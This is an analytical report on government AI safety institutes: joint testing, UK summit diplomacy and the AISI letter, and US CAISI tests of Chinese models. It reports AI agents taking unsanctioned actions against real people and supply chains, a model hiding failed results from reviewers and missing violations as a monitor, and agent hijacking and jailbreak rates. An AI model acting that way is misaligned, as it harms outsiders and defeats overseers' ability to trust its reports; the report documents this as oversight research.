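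Evaluators should also record the exact model version, the company serving it, how much reasoning they allowed and whether safeguards were on. They should check automated judges against human judgements on a sample of responses.

The guidance does not cover agents or tests of safeguards, the subjects of the two larger joint tests. It also does not explain how to interpret results, which is what a delegate needs most. Preregistration, which means fixing the plan before seeing any results, appears in the glossary as best practice but not among the steps, even though members had discussed it as early as the pilot.

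Canada's institute has gone further on what evaluators should tell the public. Its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian industry department (ISED), proposes openness as the default. It says evaluators should state the test's purpose and method, which model they tested and with what settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflict of interest. The paper illustrates uncertainty with two models that answer 83 and 87 out of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 74% to 89%, so the second may be no better. The paper says evaluators should withhold dangerous material, working jailbreaks and enough of the questions to stop developers from training on them.

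### Two readings of the focus on method

The pilot is the best evidence that the institutes had to agree on a method before reporting findings about danger. Three competent teams gave the same model the same maths test with nearly the same prompts, and their scores differed by more than five points. If the institutes had started with findings about danger, any government that disliked one could have blamed the test settings, and might have been right. Agreeing on a method before anyone knows the results also makes it harder to choose one that favours a preferred answer. Both later exercises were too small and too noisy to support a firm verdict on any model, so the institutes were right not to offer one.

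But the joint reports also became less open about the models. In the pilot, the Network identified Llama as the model behind the published scores. In the language test, it named both models, Mistral and Gemma, but labelled their results "Model A" and "Model B". In the agent test, it did not name the models. Hiding names does not correct for small samples, which call for uncertainty intervals. Mistral is a French company and Gemma comes from Google, so attaching names to the language results would have ranked a French model against an American one in a report from a Network to which both countries belong.

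The anonymity of the two models in the language test mostly kept the comparison between them out of an official document. Secrecy cannot have been its main purpose, because anyone can download the models and Singapore made the prompts public. An outsider with enough computing power could rerun the test and get a good idea of which model was which. The members may have wanted to stop journalists from ranking the models on weak data, which would be a respectable reason. Vij and colleagues do not give a reason, and there is no public record of a member asking for a result to be hidden.

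People treated the results as safety findings even with the names hidden. Despite the disclaimer, Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety* described the February report as intended to evaluate model safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cited the language test for its results on jailbreaking. Readers will use the numbers whatever the institutes call the exercise, so publishing them with their limits clearly stated would be better than insisting that they are secondary.

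The Network's later actions are the most useful evidence for choosing between the two readings. If the work on method was preparation, a joint test of a current model, using the agreed practices and reporting the results plainly, should have followed. Adan and colleagues searched in October 2026 and found no joint test after July 2025. Innocent explanations include tight budgets, confidentiality agreements with developers and the larger institutes' ability to publish their own results. Still, avoidance explains the period since the agent test better than caution about measurement does, although caution is enough to explain the pilot.

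Avoiding disputes has kept the United States in the Network and given British, Kenyan and American testers a continuing reason to compare notes, but it has left ministers with no joint finding to act on. France's institute has advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision their work will inform, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It was not obvious what decision any of the three joint tests would inform. The Network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents, and repeating the agent test would be a good way to try it out. If the institutes used only downloadable models, they could name them and publish the settings without any developer's permission.

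## The UK institute's findings and British summit diplomacy

Britain coordinates the Network, but it also publishes its own evidence about AI, often just before a meeting where it wants other governments to agree to something. Its AI Security Institute is part of the government that negotiates. In three cases between 2023 and 2026, the evidence was first a review of other people's research, then anonymous test results, and then a direct warning from the institute's directors.

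| Released | Document | Meeting that followed | Days between | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2023 | Discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI | Bletchley Park summit, 1 November 2023 | 7 | ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, as examples |
| 20 May 2024 | The institute's test results | Seoul summit, 21 May 2024 | 1 | Five, all anonymous |
| 30 November 2026 | The institute's letter to the prime minister | G20 meeting in Miami, 14 December 2026 | 14 | At least one named, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra |

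### A definition written for Bletchley Park

The institute did not exist in October 2023, so the UK government had few test results of its own. Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* reviewed what others had found. The paper defined frontier AI "for the purposes of the Summit" as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Its stated aim in discussing the risks was "to galvanize action to mitigate them", so that people could have the full benefits of the technology.

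A week later 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. Its definition of the frontier is almost the same as the British one, including the clause about matching or exceeding today's most advanced models. It mainly adds narrow AI systems that could cause similar harm. Because the definition is relative, it always refers to the newest models. Some governments worried more about older systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Declaration mentions bias and privacy elsewhere, but its passage on "particular safety risks" is about frontier systems.

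Readers can rarely trace a phrase from an evidence paper into an international declaration. The shared phrase here does not show that the paper persuaded anybody, since Britain, as host, was well placed to put its own wording into both texts.

The two documents differ more in how they treat uncertainty. The officials reported that some experts feared a catastrophe from loss of control, while many thought one very unlikely. In the Declaration, governments affirmed the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not mention this disagreement. The Declaration's wording is compatible with the paper because "potential" does not imply a particular probability. It is also easier for 28 countries to agree that something could happen than to agree on how likely it is. But a minister who read only the Declaration would not have learned that experts disagreed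 about one of the main dangers it covers.

The Declaration also called for better safety-testing tools and for governments to build up their own expertise. Britain was recommending a step it had just taken by launching its institute at the same summit.

### Five unnamed models, May 2024

The institute published its results for five language models on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. All five were already publicly available, but the institute identified them only by colours. Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute renamed to AI Security Institute* lists the four areas the institute tested: cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, agents, and jailbreaks.

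- In chemistry and biology, the institute used more than 600 private questions written by experts. Several models did about as well as people with PhD-level training.
- Several models solved simple hacking challenges meant for secondary-school students but struggled with university-level ones.
- Two models completed short agent tasks, such as simple software problems. None could plan and carry out the longer ones.
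- All five remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and some gave harmful answers to users who had made no attempt to get around the safeguards.

The jailbreak result was the most useful for Seoul, where leading companies were about to sign safety commitments. It applied to every model tested, so no company could assume that only its rivals had the problem. The other results are harder to use. For example, a government that learns "several" models have expert-level knowledge of chemistry does not know which developers to contact.

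As in the later joint tests, hiding the models' names prevented a ranking and stopped companies from advertising good results. But British officials could presumably find out which model was which, while other delegations could not. Britain would therefore have had a negotiating advantage that a testing body belonging to all the governments would not have created.

The institute was still small, and an organisation at that stage needs developers' goodwill more than it needs a dispute with one of them. In a progress report from the same week, UK AISI's chair wrote that the science ministry had employed a single AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. The institute now had over 30 technical researchers and was arranging staff exchanges with its foreign counterparts.

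### Inside a ministry

The institute has been part of a ministry from the start. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology presented *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) to Parliament with a foreword in which the minister called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute's website still describes it as a research organisation within that department. It also works with Britain's national security agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

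The institute's links to the prime minister's office are closer still. When it released its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* identified Jade Leung as both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. Findings can therefore reach the prime minister without passing through several layers of officials who do not understand them, but the same person helps to produce the evidence and advises on what to do about it. The institute's staff work for a government ministry, whereas members of the ozone treaty's technology panel are barred from taking instructions from governments.

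At that time the institute at least kept its findings apart from policy. DIGIT reported that the trends report was not meant to make recommendations. Some of the report's findings were good news for developers. The time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

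### Access by permission

British law does not require developers to give the institute their models. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but warned against relying on companies' goodwill. Under a voluntary system, a developer can refuse to share a model before launching it, keep quiet about an incident, or do nothing when public testers and the company disagree about how safe a model is. Their list of ten gaps in the British framework puts the lack of statutory powers to obtain models second and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims third. They also want a power to restrict or halt deployment.

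UK AISI had tested more than 30 leading models by the end of 2025. It attributes companies' cooperation to the quality of its work, which it calls rigorous, reproducible and "grounded in real-world risk". That is probably part of the explanation, but companies also get free expert testing, and a government that receives models voluntarily has less reason to legislate.

This kind of dependence could affect what the institute publishes even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose the institute finds a serious weakness in a model two weeks before release. The developer asks for time to fix it, which is reasonable because publishing a working attack would help attackers. By the time the fix is ready, the finding is about an old version and looks less urgent. The institute will want access to the developer's next model in six months, so it may describe the weakness in general terms or include it in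 an average across several companies. Each decision has a good justification, but an outsider would see only a bland report.

The record from 2026 is better than this would predict. On 4 August the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed an accident in the institute's own testing. The institute had run a hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute published the report a week after discovering the problem. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

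The institute could hardly have kept that incident quiet, since it affected outsiders. A result from September is better evidence of independence because nothing forced the institute to publish it. UK AISI named OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the headline and reported that, in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

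Since May 2024, the institute has become more willing to embarrass the companies it depends on. What it has chosen not to publish is unknown, and a company that took offence could still withhold its next model from the institute. Some parliamentarians doubt that the voluntary system is enough. In a letter released by UK Parliament after an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, one asked ministers whether companies' voluntary commitments remained sufficient. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute in October as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew.

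### The letter of 29 November 2026

In late November, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The institute posted it the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The letter's central claim is that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, which appears to be speeding up development.

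The directors prominently hedged their conclusion. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They added that clear proof of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way", as Self (2026) reported in *Burnham*. They were firmer about safeguards, and saw no reliable evidence that current techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

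*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of their evidence, some of which came from the companies. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI had valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. The OpenAI figure measures how much AI the company used, not how much progress the AI made. For both figures, the institute relied on the companies' accounts of their own work, a habit that independent testing is supposed to correct.

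The institute itself also found that GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also see the written reasoning. In 85% of runs, the model suspected that it was being tested. That suspicion makes the other results a poorer guide to ordinary use, but it supports the directors' broader point that oversight is getting harder.

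A further result concerned cyberattacks. The institute had earlier found that the length of hacking task AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The difference is larger than it sounds. If the doubling time is d months, then:

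growth in one year = 2^(12/d)

A one-hour task grows to about 2.8 hours after a year if task length doubles every eight months, and to about 5.3 hours if it doubles every five months.

### How Burnham used the letter

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, but not whether anyone asked the directors to write it. They may have written it because the evidence alarmed them, or because Downing Street wanted something that Burnham could cite the next day. The letter would be stronger evidence of an independent warning if the directors wrote it out of alarm. A brief statement from the institute or Downing Street could settle why they wrote it.

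The prime minister was due before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question him, on Monday 30 November. His office published its press notice at 3.14 that afternoon and the AI Security Institute (2026) letter, on a separate page, ten minutes later. Journalists therefore had the prime minister's interpretation before the evidence, though probably only because somebody uploaded one page before the other. MPs had little time to read the letter before they questioned him about it. His office posted his two-page follow-up to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026), shortly before eight that evening.

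The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes Burnham reading the directors' conclusion aloud, including its hedge, "highly uncertain". He also told MPs that the outlook was not "all doom".

The press notice was worded less carefully. It omits the directors' uncertainty and quotes Burnham as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". His phrase had some basis, since the directors had written that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", but their wording left more room for doubt about where things were heading. The notice also describes progress as "much faster than anyone expected", which is too strong, since some researchers had been predicting something like it for years.

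Burnham linked the letter to a cyberattack that had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. He said that AI tools seemed to have enabled it, though investigators were still at work. He added that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Neither Woollacott nor The Straits Times gives the totals, so it is unclear whether there were a few attacks or hundreds. Even a large number would mostly involve people misusing AI, which is a different problem from AI improving itself beyond anyone's control and may need different rules.

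He then proposed that leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agree a "Manchester Compact" at their November 2027 summit, during Britain's presidency of the group. The compact would have four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. And AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

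Burnham had the idea before the letter. More than two months earlier, on 22 September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham planned to use the presidency to broker a global agreement and was presenting Britain as an honest broker. The institute's findings could have strengthened his conviction since then, but in public they were used to support a plan he already had.

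### Rules abroad before rules at home

Twelve days earlier, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had asked the government to put into British law something close to the third guardrail, independent checks. Governments normally have two months to answer such a committee's report, so a reply would be due in January 2027. Burnham gave a partial answer on 30 November. Asked whether he would introduce an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

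In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation, with stronger independent oversight and duties proportionate to the risk. The government replied formally on 20 November, emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators. Ten days later Burnham told MPs that the world had to draw "a line in the sand". An existing cyber security bill lets ministers add some requirements, but he accepted that it does not address the wider problem.

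A foreign delegate could reasonably ask why Britain wants the G20 to agree to checks that its own law does not require. The best reply is that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. The committee itself noted that they are beyond Britain's jurisdiction, so a national law might do little except persuade companies to release their models elsewhere first. That is a fair reason to seek an international agreement, but a weaker one for leaving the institute without any legal right to a model that a company already sells in Britain. Disagreement within the government may explain the delay better. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

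### Useful timing and the look of advocacy

The argument for publishing findings before a meeting is that they are more relevant then. The jailbreak results would have been less useful to anyone in Seoul a week after the companies had signed. The directors' warning about late proof is a version of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described. Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act.

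Publishing the letter is also better than citing a private briefing, the alternative prime ministers usually have. Because the letter is public, anyone can compare the prime minister's words with the directors' and see where he left out their uncertainty.

The objection is that Burnham decided when the public would see the letter, and he released it on the day he promoted the plan it supported. He might also have published a letter saying the danger was exaggerated, but nobody outside the government can know. The institute has no fixed date for such letters, so the public cannot infer anything from the months without one. Funding adds to the suspicion, because the latest Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI and into cyber defences, and a body that warns of growing risks is also making a case for its own funding. None of this makes the findings wrong, and others with access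 to the named models could check the results, but it gives a delegation that dislikes the findings an easy reason to ignore them.

The institute's next task will make the problem worse. Before the Miami meeting, it is due to publish details of new international standards for governments to discuss. Its trends report a year earlier had avoided recommendations. If the institute now both measures the risk and proposes the remedy, critics of the remedy will have a motive to attack the measurements. The ozone treaty's technology panel manages to combine similar roles, but the treaty's parties jointly ask it for technical advice, whereas the request to the institute came from one government that is promoting a compact.

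Britain has a better claim to be an honest broker than the United States or China, since it has fewer leading developers to protect. But it has interests of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London, and the committee expects that selling AI testing and assurance abroad could bring Britain growth and influence. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Burnham's plan needs the support of the United States and China. Neither country was involved in the letter, and Britain's offer to share the institute's expertise would let them check the institute's results only if it includes the tests themselves.

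## The US centre's tests of Chinese models

The British institute's letter supported a proposed global agreement. Its American counterpart's mandate includes comparing American AI with that of rival countries. Since September 2025 it has published tests of models from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. A year after the first of these, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, where the tests could also be used.

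### A new mandate

By May 2025 officials planned to rename the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). An early draft of the announcement, Axios reported, left the institute's responsibilities largely the same. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

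CAISI still makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and looks for threats to national security, but it concentrates on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its mandate also covers the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems, foreign influence through them, and the state of international competition. CAISI is also supposed to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

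The administration has since adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate on NIST's CAISSI page is almost the same as before, with "SI" in place of "AI".

CAISI's mandate determines much of what it examines. It looks at whether a Chinese model is popular and whether the model repeats Communist Party positions, which matter more to American trade and security policy than to assessing whether the model is dangerous.

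### DeepSeek, September 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The first came out on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, a mix of public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

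NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* puts Lutnick's verdict near the top and CAISI's results further down.

| Subject | Opening of the announcement | CAISI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" | The best American model won on almost every benchmark, by most in hacking and software |
| Cost | DeepSeek lags | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
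| Security | Relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted" | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests; American models answered 8% |
| Adoption | DeepSeek lags | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January |

"Trailing far behind" is a fair description of some of the results. In December, as part of its next evaluation, CAISI published scores for most of the same models, including these percentages of tasks solved:

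| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

A minister who read only Lutnick's sentence would not have known how much the results varied by subject and by US model. DeepSeek's model was far behind GPT-5 in hacking but about one point behind the leader in general knowledge. It beat Opus 4 in maths and narrowly beat it in science, and it beat gpt-oss on everything in the table except hacking.

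The claim about cost is weaker still. The 35% saving came from a single comparison with GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). That comparison does not show that American models in general cost less, and the announcement gives no costs for the other three American models. Choosing a small, cheap model is reasonable, though, if the question is how little a customer can pay for a given level of performance. Crypto News Navigator's *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk* relayed a complaint that CAISI had left out newer and cheaper DeepSeek models. Any large test has to fix its list of models at some point, so that objection applies mainly to the announcement's generalisations about DeepSeek.

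The security findings are better supported. CAISI tested agent hijacking with hidden instructions, as the Network had in its agent test. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to obey these instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. The announcement does not give the underlying rates, and a ratio of 12 could mean 1% against 12% or 5% against 60%. But R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most secure model, so CAISI had not chosen an especially weak one, and the jailbreaking gap, 94% for R1-0528 against 8% for the American models, is too large for prompt settings to explain easily.

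CAISI tested political content with 190 sensitive questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The headline result was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American ones. The gap was wider in Chinese. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that V3.1 echoed them in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2% to 3% for American models. An American government agency decided which narratives were misleading, so Beijing was never going to accept its judgements, even if they were all correct.

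Daily Security Review notes that CAISI's technical report acknowledged limits. The announcement mentions no limits apart from the remark about the simulated environment, and it gives no margins of error. By the standard in the first section, it distorted the findings on performance and cost. Political interests explain the emphasis well enough, since Lutnick credited the president's plan and promised "continued U.S. leadership in AI". Anyone who read the whole announcement could still find the results.

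### Later tests, and better ones

The December evaluation covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American models in hacking and software engineering. The model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

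In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro and turned the gap into time. It first combined nine benchmarks into one score, using a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then rescaled the ability scores so that each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times V4's, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. The American model closest to V4 in ability was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI therefore put V4 about eight months behind the frontier.

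By DeepSeek's own figures, the gap was about two months. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference from CAISI's estimate. On the public GPQA benchmark, V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can choose benchmarks that favour their models, and public questions may have been in a model's training data. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to check its settings. Both steps are good answers to a charge of bias, but a Chinese tester still cannot rerun PortBench, and CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from only a subset of the tasks.

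CAISI also gave a rule for its cost comparison this time. It excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher, a result Lutnick would have had trouble boasting about. CAISI did not present the rule as a reply to critics of the 2025 comparison, but it addresses much of their objection.

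CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) was fairer still. CAISI set Z.ai's claims beside its own results and commented on the differences. For the maths tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends; scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of an American model from six months earlier.

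None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but it resisted newly devised attacks less well than closed American models did. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of the ten tasks that involved writing working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did.

The safeguard tests in that assessment favoured the American models, because CAISI left on the filters that American companies run around their models but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any. This is the right comparison for judging the risk from a criminal who downloads GLM-5.2, but the results may not apply to Z.ai's online service, which CAISI did not test.

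A week later, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published a joint test of Moonshot's next model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights was four days away, so defenders still had a little time. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It never managed the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts, while the leading American models averaged 20. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if given initial access.

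None of these four later publications quotes the commerce secretary. They still chart "U.S. and PRC models" against each other, as the mandate requires, but they show how CAISI reached its numbers and where the Chinese model does better.

### Months behind

UK AISI had looked at some of the same models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July 2026, which does not mention China. The paper compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one from just under seven months earlier. UK AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025.

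CAISI had separately matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to the same four-month-old model, Opus 4.6, which makes the lower figure more credible. The upper figure is less reliable because it rests on fewer tests. On the main test, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier that was not at the frontier even then. UK AISI had not published the internal tests behind the earlier range, so outsiders cannot check how much the gap narrowed. It also warned against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

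Lutnick took a long lag to mean that America was winning, whereas UK AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare, and considers it short. Preparation matters because a developer cannot monitor users or withdraw access once a model's weights are public.

A lag in months can also shrink while the difference in ability grows. The closed models that UK AISI matched to GLM-5.2 dated from February 2026 or earlier. In April, two new American models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. One of them, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, scored 57% on an exploit-writing benchmark in CAISI's tests, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. A minister told only that China was four months behind might think its models were much closer in ability than they were.

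The think tank CNAS (2026) has argued for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. The Kimi K3 test shows why this is useful, because a small company deciding whether to fix its network learns more from knowing that one in ten of the model's attacks succeeded than from knowing the model's place on a trend line.

### Could the findings serve the talks?

On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the discussion excluded export controls on advanced chips. Trump and Xi Jinping met later that week. Afterwards the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026)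 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House did not define an incident. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel.

The talks have come closest to CAISI's work in a remark Bessent made before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

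There is no public evidence that either side in the talks has cited a CAISI finding, that CAISI's findings led to the talks, or that its staff will take part. CAISI's domestic role is also uncertain. An executive order in June put the Treasury and two security agencies in the lead on government access to unreleased models and left NIST with a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether that system would connect with CAISI's testing.

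The competitive framing would make the findings harder to use. A Chinese delegation can hardly discuss a test result labelled as evidence about an "adversary", or concede that its ruling party's positions are misleading. Bessent said in June that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). That gives Chinese officials some reason to ask whether an American warning about a Chinese model is meant to make it safer or to drive away its customers. By refusing to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the US also removed one neutral text that both delegations could have cited.

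But a rival has a strong motive to look for faults, and some of the faults CAISI found would worry Beijing too. A criminal using Kimi K3 can attack Chinese companies as easily as American ones. GLM-5.2's weights and several of the benchmarks are public, so Chinese testers could check much of the work without trusting CAISI.

China could also cite the same results, because they show that the models best at hacking are American, at least with their companies' filters switched off. American negotiators could answer that a company can restrict a closed model, but nobody can recall an open one. Both points are correct, and they suggest that the two governments could discuss something narrower than which country is ahead, such as what each should tell the other when one of its companies is about to release a model that can break into networks unaided.

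The GLM-5.2 assessment would be a much better starting document for that purpose than the 2025 announcement. China would also want to present tests of its own. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology started an initiative to pool testing resources internationally, according to Tanner and colleagues. Testers on both sides could run the same public benchmark on the same downloadable model and compare scores, as the American, British and Singaporean teams did in 2024. Neither side would then have to reveal a private test or give the other access to an unreleased model.

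## What makes assessments credible and influential

Even if American and Chinese testers ran the same benchmark and agreed on the score, both governments could still ignore it. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied why governments act on some environmental assessments and disregard others. Some researchers think the difference depends mostly on how experts organise the work, while others think the depth of political conflict usually matters more.

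### The evidence for the three criteria

The case for judging assessments by credibility, relevance and legitimacy comes largely from the Global Environmental Assessment project, a research programme. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) introduces nine case studies from the project. One is about why a 1985 climate assessment at Villach, Austria, transformed the debate when earlier ones had not. Another compares how Poland and Bulgaria responded to assessments that the European Union and the World Bank had commissioned. A third is about why some farmers in Zimbabwe used El Niño forecasts in their planting decisions and others did not.

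At first the researchers planned to call an assessment influential if it changed what governments or others did. They found this too narrow, because the effects can be indirect and take years to appear. They then looked for changes anywhere in an "issue domain", which includes who takes part in a debate, what they want and believe, how they describe the problem, and what they do about it. The case-study researchers tried to separate the changes an assessment had caused from those with other causes.

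The wider test captures slow effects but makes it hard to say that an assessment failed. Projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal policy in Maine and Hawaii, yet the book presents them as contributors to long-term change. Under the original test, they would have looked much closer to failures.

The researchers found that a report's influence depended more on how scientists and officials had worked together before and after publication than on its content or the links between its producers and users. They had expected content and those links to explain most of the differences in influence. They also found that credible science was not enough if users thought it irrelevant or the process unfair. Influence also varied by audience. Global assessments of climate and biodiversity had much less effect in India than in developed countries, and the National Academies' *Analysis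 of Global Change Assessments* (2007) repeated this point about developing countries in general.

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) gives more detail on how the three criteria work in practice, drawing on water management on the American Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, international agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and state officials chose the questions for a computer model of the local aquifer, such as what would happen if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal scientists contributed the complex modelling, and local technicians measured the wells. Two local officials who answered to both sides managed the exchanges. In parts of Texas, water managers were ready to limit pumping by the late 1990s, but they had no such links with scientists and lacked the evidence to persuade their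 constituents.

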